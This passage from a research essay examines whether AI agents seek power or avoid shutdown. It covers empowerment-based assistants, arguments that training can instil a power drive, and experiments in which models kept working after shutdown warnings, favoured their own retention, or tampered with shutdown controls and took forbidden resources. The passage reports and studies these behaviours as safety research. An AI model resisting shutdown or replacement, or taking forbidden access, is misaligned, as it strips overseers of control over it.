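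The difference between the two objectives is clear only for the assistants that could move any box. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant serving an inferred goal treats the bystander's movements as noise, which it can remove by freezing the bystander. The empowerment calculation already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so it gives the assistant less reason to interfere. On this evidence, maximizing a user's empowerment is less dangerous to others than serving the user's goal directly, though it still disempowered the bystander in at least a quarter of the layouts. These percentages don't measure how much power the bystanders lost, only how often they lost it.

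Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximized the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They compared it with the original empowerment-maximizing assistant in another 110 layouts. The original had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those cases and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Someone also has to decide how much each person's options should count, and with many bystanders the assistant would need to know what each of them can do.

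### From reaching goals to having influence

Cannell's proposal rewards influence, while Heitzig and Potham's rewards the ability to reach goals. In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, worked out how the two are related. They connect them through a third quantity, goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. The connection is a chain of bounds:

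B ≤ I(G; ξ) ≤ I(A → ξ) ≤ E.

Here G is the person's goal, ξ is the sequence of states that follows, A is the person's actions and E is their closed-loop empowerment. The chain has three links:

1. If people usually reach the goals they pursue, an observer can usually tell the goal from the result. The ability to reach goals therefore guarantees a minimum amount of revelation, B.
2. A goal can affect the world only through the person's actions. Revelation, I(G; ξ), therefore can't exceed the information that those actions pass to later states, I(A → ξ).
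3. Empowerment is the most information that any way of acting could pass on, so it is at least as high as the amount that the person's actual behaviour passes on.

The minimum B applies only if all *N* goals are equally likely in advance and no sequence of states satisfies two of them. If the observer guesses wrong with probability *e*, then B = log₂ *N* − H(e) − e log₂(*N* − 1), where H(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability *e*. With two goals and *e* = 0.1, B is about 0.53 bits.

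The chain gives no guarantee in reverse, so high empowerment doesn't imply that people can reach their goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct two cases in which an assistant that relied on the wrong quantity would fail completely.

In one example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. The assistant can either offer a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals, or open the way to the goals and lock the switches. If it offers the board, the person can flip one switch or do nothing at each step, which allows 8³ = 512 different histories and gives 9 bits of empowerment. If it opens the way to the goals, the person can go to any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or to none of them, which allows 13 histories and gives about 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximizes the person's empowerment would offer the board, even though this leaves every goal out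 of reach. Adding more switches or steps can make its preference for the board arbitrarily strong.

The other failure involves controls wired the wrong way round. A person has two possible goals, and a working control panel delivers the chosen one 90% of the time and neither the rest of the time. If the assistant swaps the wires, the panel delivers the other goal 90% of the time, and the chance of getting the chosen one falls to zero. Goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap learns just as much from the result. Empowerment doesn't change either, because the person can still produce the same results.

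This example assumes that the person keeps pressing the button for the goal they want. With two buttons, anyone would soon notice the swap and press the other one. The problem is more serious when the controls are complicated or the person can choose only once. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention an earlier method meant to detect bad wiring, which assumes that people give more erratic commands when controls are unintuitive. Checking whether people reach their goals doesn't require that assumption.

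The measures agree better in less contrived worlds. In 50,000 random situations with eight actions and five outcomes, average empowerment was 0.585 bits and average revelation was 0.497 bits. When the situations were divided into groups of 50, the one with the highest empowerment also had the highest revelation in 57.8% of groups. But every outcome was a possible goal and no controls were miswired, so neither failure could occur.

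Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also propose a way to monitor deployed systems. It compares *p*, the share of interactions in which people get what they were pursuing, with *q*, the share they would get by chance. Goal revelation is then at least

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

If people succeed 90% of the time and chance would give 25%, the score is about 1.37 bits. A system that always prevented people from succeeding would also score above zero, at about 0.42 bits, so an operator has to check that the success rate *p* is higher than the chance rate *q*. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn against training a system to raise this score, because that would corrupt the measurement.

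Measures of goal attainment depend on the list of possible goals. Suppose a designer counted every setting of the seven switches as a goal. A person with the board can reach 64 settings in three steps, which is 6 bits of individual power by Heitzig and Potham's formula. If the board is frozen and the way is open, they can reach only the four original goals and the current setting, which is about 2.3 bits. The robot would therefore offer the useless board. Counting goals prevents this failure only if the list leaves out things that nobody wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also warn that a robot could game the choice of list.

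## Whether training can create a drive for power, and how to recognise one

The assistants that maximized people's empowerment did so because designers had given them that objective. Training can also leave an agent with a motive that nobody chose. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, give the example of an agent that learned to play CoinRun, a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the end anyway. Both aims had earned the same reward throughout training, so the agent had no reason to learn one rather than the other.

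Training could lead an agent to want power instead of the intended goal. If the agent has to gain some power in nearly every task it completes, the rewards are consistent both with wanting to complete tasks and with wanting power.

### Power that comes with every success

Turner argues that this is likely to happen:

1. People will set up AI systems to complete tasks reliably on their own.
2. Training will reinforce the behaviour that completes tasks, and the behaviour will carry over to new situations.
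3. Many tasks require power, such as money, computing time or access to accounts.
4. The systems will complete these tasks by gaining power.
5. Training will therefore reinforce power-seeking again and again.
6. The parts of the network that training strengthens will probably favour gaining power for the system itself, and not only for the user.

A drive for power created by training need not involve scheming or a long-term goal. Turner imagines a system that reserves a little more computing time than it needs, or skims some of the money it makes for its user into its own account. More dangerously, it might copy itself to other computers "just in case" and explain that this helps it serve the user. He thinks chatbots may have learned to flatter people in a similar way, because flattery brought approval on many kinds of question.

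Closer supervision may not prevent training from creating a drive for power, because an agent that seeks power only to finish a task and an agent that wants power for its own sake take the same actions during training. Rewarding those actions can reinforce either motive. Turner is therefore interested in training signals that depend on what happens inside the network.

The sixth step is the weakest, because an agent could also learn to gain power only when a task calls for it. If training includes enough tasks in which extra power is useless, forbidden or takes a lot of time or resources to gain, this agent and one with a drive for power no longer earn the same reward. Similarly, agents that seek the coin in CoinRun would earn different rewards from agents that just run right if the coin moved around. How likely training is to create a drive for power therefore depends on the mix of tasks,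 which Turner's argument doesn't specify.

Turner predicts that AI agents will be easier to steer toward power than toward other goals. He also predicts that they will seek power in situations unlike their training, in ways that don't seem to be part of any larger plan. He admits that both predictions are vague.

One commenter replies that both predictions already hold and that ordinary instrumental drives explain them. An agent that has to handle many kinds of tasks should keep some savings and buy some insurance, even if it can't say what they are for. Every agent must also at some point stop deliberating and act. A muscle's contraction serves a purpose even though the muscle does no reasoning. On this view, the habit Turner describes is just how a network implements an instrumental drive. Turner answers that he means the agent as a whole, which would seek power without any larger plan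 that called for it.

The two accounts differ in one observable way. An agent that seeks power only because it is useful should stop once it knows that it has no further use for power, or that the drawbacks outweigh the benefits, but a habit strengthened by thousands of earlier successes might continue. Another commenter similarly argues that an agent with this habit would tend to seek too much power because seeking power had worked so often. Power-seeking unjustified by the agent's task would therefore be evidence of a habit. Turner's first prediction, about how easily an agent can be steered toward power, doesn't help distinguish the accounts.

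### A bonus for having choices

Some training algorithms reward open options more directly, although they aren't usually described that way. A reinforcement learning program can settle too early on a mediocre strategy. To prevent this, developers often add a bonus for choosing actions more randomly, called entropy regularization. The program then maximizes its reward plus α times the entropy of its choices, where α is called the temperature. Soft actor-critic, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues used to train their four-legged robot, is one such algorithm.

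The bonus also changes which states the agent prefers. In the form that *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017) gives for continuous actions, the value of a state involves an integral. With a finite number of actions, the integral becomes a sum:

V = α ln Σ exp(Q(a)/α),

where Q(a) is the value of taking action *a* and continuing from there. If four actions all have the same value Q, the sum is 4 exp(Q/α), so V = Q + α ln 4. With α at 0.1, the state is worth about 0.14 more than a state with a single action of the same value. If every later step also offers four equally good actions and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the bonuses add up to about 13.9. An agent would give up a good deal of ordinary reward for that.

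This objective adds the maximum occupancy principle, with β set to 0, to an ordinary reward, so actions that have no effect still count towards the bonus. But the bonus counts only actions nearly as good as the best one. If one action is worth 1 more than each of the other three, those three add almost nothing at this temperature.

The effect on language models is much less clear. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* how the framework applies to these models. The state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the next state is that text plus the new token.

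Widely used training methods for language models, such as GRPO and DAPO, leave out the entropy bonus. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, found that adding the bonus to GRPO brought little improvement. A model chooses among perhaps a hundred thousand tokens, nearly all of them wrong at any given point, and the bonus makes all the wrong ones more likely. In a simulated problem with 100,000 actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal but not when one or five were. Shen then restricted the bonus to the most probable tokens, which improved results in mathematics.

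Developers also care about randomness because they want to avoid "entropy collapse", in which a model training on problems with checkable answers soon gives nearly the same response every time (*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) lists several remedies. Some add an entropy term to the objective, while others, such as Clip-Higher, change the limits on how far a single update can raise a token's probability. Changing the limits preserves randomness without rewarding the model for it, so it isn't an option-keeping objective.

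*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) discusses another way to preserve entropy, which is to penalise the model for departing from an earlier version of itself. Like other penalties measured against a default policy, this does not reward a state for having more actions.

Even when a training method rewards token entropy, the reward has little to do with options in the world. A model can choose from the same vocabulary after almost any text, and every sequence of tokens produces a different text. Its empowerment over the text is therefore the same almost everywhere, as it is for an agent whose sensor records every past action. Token entropy can be high when a model locked out of an account apologizes, since it can word the apology in thousands of ways, and low when a model with administrator rights deletes a database with one predictable command.

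Token entropy also lacks the subtraction in the formula for empowerment. Kiefer notes that this subtraction favours actions reliably linked to what the agent observes. If the outcome is whether the account opens, and the account stays locked however the model words its request, empowerment is zero.

An entropy bonus for every token could still encourage a model to keep writing, since each new token is another chance to be random. Shen reports that controlling the bonus helps prevent an explosion in response length. A model that delays ending its answer resembles an agent that avoids a state with no further actions, but this is very different from resisting an operator. Judging by the published methods, entropy regularization seems a plausible source of option-keeping in robots and game-playing programs but an unlikely one in language models.

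### Goals that fit the training

A trained agent might avoid shutdown even without a drive for power. The 2021 theorem concerned goals in general, whereas Krakovna and Kramar consider only goals that fit what the agent did in training. Their argument builds on Turner and Tadepalli's:

1. Call a goal training-compatible if everything the trained agent does in the training situations is the best way to pursue it. In CoinRun, getting the coin and reaching the end of the level are both training-compatible.
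2. Put the agent in a new state, from which it can't reach any state that it saw in training. The values of the states ahead had no effect on training, so swapping them turns one training-compatible goal into another.
3. Take a goal that favours shutting down. Swap the value of shutdown with the value of a state that the agent can reach and keep revisiting. The agent collects the value of shutdown only once, but it collects the other value on every visit. If it cares enough about the future, it should now avoid shutdown.
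4. If there are *n* such states, every goal that favours shutdown has *n* partners that favour avoiding it. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore favour avoiding it.

The third step requires a state's discounted visits to add up to more than one. If γ is 0.9, a state that the agent can reach in ten steps and then stay in has about 3.9 discounted visits, so it qualifies. If nine states qualify, avoiding shutdown is better under at least 90% of the training-compatible goals.

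This share is a probability only if training is equally likely to produce each compatible goal, as Krakovna and Kramar assume. Their other assumptions are that the agent learns a goal, that there are finitely many states and actions, that no reward is negative, that the agent is far-sighted, and that the new situation is completely cut off from the old ones.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. Adding bad options doesn't make a good choice much less likely, as in his example of helping an old lady across the street. Someone who has never seen an unguarded albino snake still knows not to steal it, and trained networks also apply what they have learned to new cases. A model that has learned to honour shutdown requests in many situations will probably honour one in a slightly different situation.

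As with the 2021 theorem, Turner objected to the assumption that the agent learns a goal of this kind, which he said is already known to be false for some trained agents. Krakovna agreed that the assumption is strong but said the result concerns standard reinforcement learning and wasn't meant for language models. Another participant defended the assumption on the grounds that an agent can act as if it maximized a reward function without storing one. Even then, the theorem assumes that every compatible reward function is equally likely. Thorstad's objection is therefore more serious, and figures such as 90% shouldn't serve as forecasts for real systems.

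The shutdown avoidance that Krakovna and Kramar describe is instrumental, since the agent stays on to reach states it values. A drive for power could be one of the training-compatible goals, but it would have no special weight if all those goals were equally likely. Turner's argument requires training to favour that drive over the alternatives.

Training can also work against a preference for staying on. Thorstad describes an experiment by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who rewarded agents in small grids for showing no preference between short and long runs. The agents learned to choose different lengths about equally often and to collect nearly as many coins as possible within each. Thorstad objects that such agents also pass up coins that only a longer run would let them reach. That may be a serious drawback in a useful system, but the experiment shows that training can produce competent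 agents without a preference for longer runs.

### Measuring control in language-model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, developed a way to estimate effective empowerment from records of what an agent read and did. A neural network predicts which text the agent will see later, first from the current text alone and then with the agent's action included. The more the action improves the prediction, the more influence the agent has. In small puzzles where the exact empowerment was known, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values.

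In one experiment, an agent had to find a password on a hidden page and log in to the administration panel of an online shop. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones. (True empowerment can't be negative, so the negative value is an estimation error.) An overseer could therefore use these estimates to notice when an agent gains important access, without a list of things to watch for.

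The overseer can't tell from an agent's estimated empowerment why it wanted access. The agent in this experiment had to log in to do its job, and Song and colleagues write that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean power-seeking. A score can also rise by accident. On a copy of Reddit, one model left the test environment for outside websites in about 40% of its runs, apparently because it confused the copy with the real site. This raised its estimated empowerment while it failed its tasks.

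### Do models resist being switched off?

Thorstad reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models maths problems. Partway through, the models were warned that their next request for a problem would run a script to shut them down. Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, still answered later problems in 88% to 95% of runs. When the models were instructed to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instructions put shutdown above everything else.

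Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that the operators would wipe them and replace them with a more capable model. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted more after hearing this. The original resistance therefore looks more like the result of conflicting instructions than of a drive to stay on.

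Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, reduced the ambiguity by letting agents check whether a request came from an authorized operator. They inserted six kinds of shutdown request at ten points in 150 recorded tasks and conversations, which gave 63,000 tests across seven models. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on software repairs, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% on real conversations with developers. The highest rate for any model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks. Rates were mostly higher in earlier runs with no way to check requests. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, failed to comply in 23% of command-line tests without the check and in none with it.

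The models often gave reasons for not complying. In the developer conversations, the model put the task first in 26% of the non-compliant replies, called the request suspicious in 21% and said the work was nearly finished in 8%. These reasons suggest an instrumental motive or a misunderstanding, but Biyani and colleagues warn that the stated reasons don't establish what motivated the model.

One of the six requests comes closer to separating the motives. In it, the agent was told that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the agent's changes. This removes the reason to continue for an agent that cares only about the task, but not for one that values staying active. This request had the lowest non-compliance rate in all three settings. In the developer conversations, the rate was 0.3%, compared with 2.7% for a plain request to stop. The difference favours the instrumental explanation,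 though the wording of the two requests also differs in other ways.

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) looked for inconsistency instead of resistance. They gave 23 models 1,000 scenarios in which a new system scored slightly higher than the one in use. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the current system and once as its possible replacement. The researchers counted how often a model chose to keep the current system when playing that role, but to replace it when playing the new one. The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 that answers without reasoning first, and 13 of the 23 models exceeded 40%.

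These rates are high, but the preference depends on the role. The same model argues for replacing the old system when it plays the new one, which is also what we would expect if it were advocating for whichever system it was assigned. Reasoning before answering reduced the rate in one family of models from 76.6% to 33.2%. The test can't separate intrinsic from instrumental motives, because nothing happened to the models after they answered and they had no continuing task that a replacement would interrupt.

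### Shortcuts that no longer help

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, come closest to testing the difference. They gave ten models seven office tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. For example, an agent short of computing credits could take some from another team, and an agent on a machine about to be shut down could tamper with the shutdown controls. Each task had eight versions, and each model tried every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut.

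The table shows the rates for six of the versions, each with 210 runs.

| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 1.9% |
| The same, but the task is critical | 1.9% |
| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut allowed but useless for the task | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 17.6% |

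The most informative comparison is between the two versions that allowed the shortcut. The models almost never took credits, access or running time when these didn't help with the task, although an agent that wanted them for their own sake would still have had a reason to. The models took the shortcut most often when they couldn't finish the task without it, and a review of the 86 cases found that they had tried the official procedure first in at least 74.

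This is evidence against a strong intrinsic drive in these ten models, and it favours the instrumental account. It doesn't rule out a weak drive, because taking a useless shortcut requires some effort and not every shortcut would have given the agent more options. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also point out that behaviour alone doesn't reveal a model's goals. Their tasks were short, whereas Turner's argument concerns systems that have gained power in task after task.

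### A dead end that pays more

A sharper test would measure whether an agent gives up reward to keep its options open. Suppose an agent must choose between a dead end and an open area. The dead end gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent with nothing further to do. The open area gives a reward of 0.5 and lets the agent move freely for five steps, which gives it 5.93 bits of empowerment, as on the open grid. The agent knows there are no other rewards.

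An agent that wants only the payment takes the dead end. If an agent also values each bit of empowerment at *w*, the open area is worth 0.5 + 5.93*w*. This exceeds the dead end's value of 1 when *w* is more than 0.5/5.93, or about 0.084. Above that threshold, the agent gives up half the payment for options it will never need.

A single choice shows only whether *w* is above or below this threshold. To measure *w*, the experimenter can raise the reward in the open area until the agent switches. If it switches at 0.8, *w* is about 0.2/5.93, or 0.034 per bit. The experimenter should also change the number of options while keeping the rewards fixed. If the open area offers only 25 reachable cells, or 4.64 bits, the threshold rises to about 0.108. An agent with *w* at 0.1 would then choose the larger area but not the smaller one, while an agent that only avoids dead ends would treat both areas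 alike.

For a language-model agent, the dead end could be giving up its administrator rights to do a final job as well as possible, and the open area could be keeping those rights and doing the job less well. The reward would have to be something the agent has been shown to work for, since points that an experimenter invents may not affect its behavior. A model that recognizes the test might also choose whatever it predicts the experimenter will approve of.

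An agent with no intrinsic desire for options could still choose the open area for several reasons:

- It may be uncertain about the goal. Suppose it suspects that the experimenter has mixed up the payments, so that the dead end is really worth 0 and the open area 1. It should choose the open area if it thinks the chance of this is more than one in three.
- It may expect later tasks. If it could do another task worth 1 from the open area but not from the dead end, it should choose the open area whenever it thinks such a task is more likely than not.
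- It may be acting from habit. If open places paid better throughout its training, it may go there without comparing the payments at all.

Experience can remove the first two. The agent can collect both payments many times and learn that each run ends at the stated point. Telling the agent this may not be enough, because an agent that has worked on long series of tasks has good reason to expect another task.

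Habit is harder to rule out. If the agent keeps learning during the test, a habit that hurts its performance should fade, but a network that no longer changes may repeat it indefinitely. The experimenter can check whether the choice depends on how many options are open and whether it recurs in places that look nothing like the training environment. A preference for the colour of the open area would fail both checks. A habit that passed both, and that the agent kept up even when it did worse at its task as a result, would be the kind of power-seeking that Turner describes, even if an instrumental drive had once worked through the same habit.
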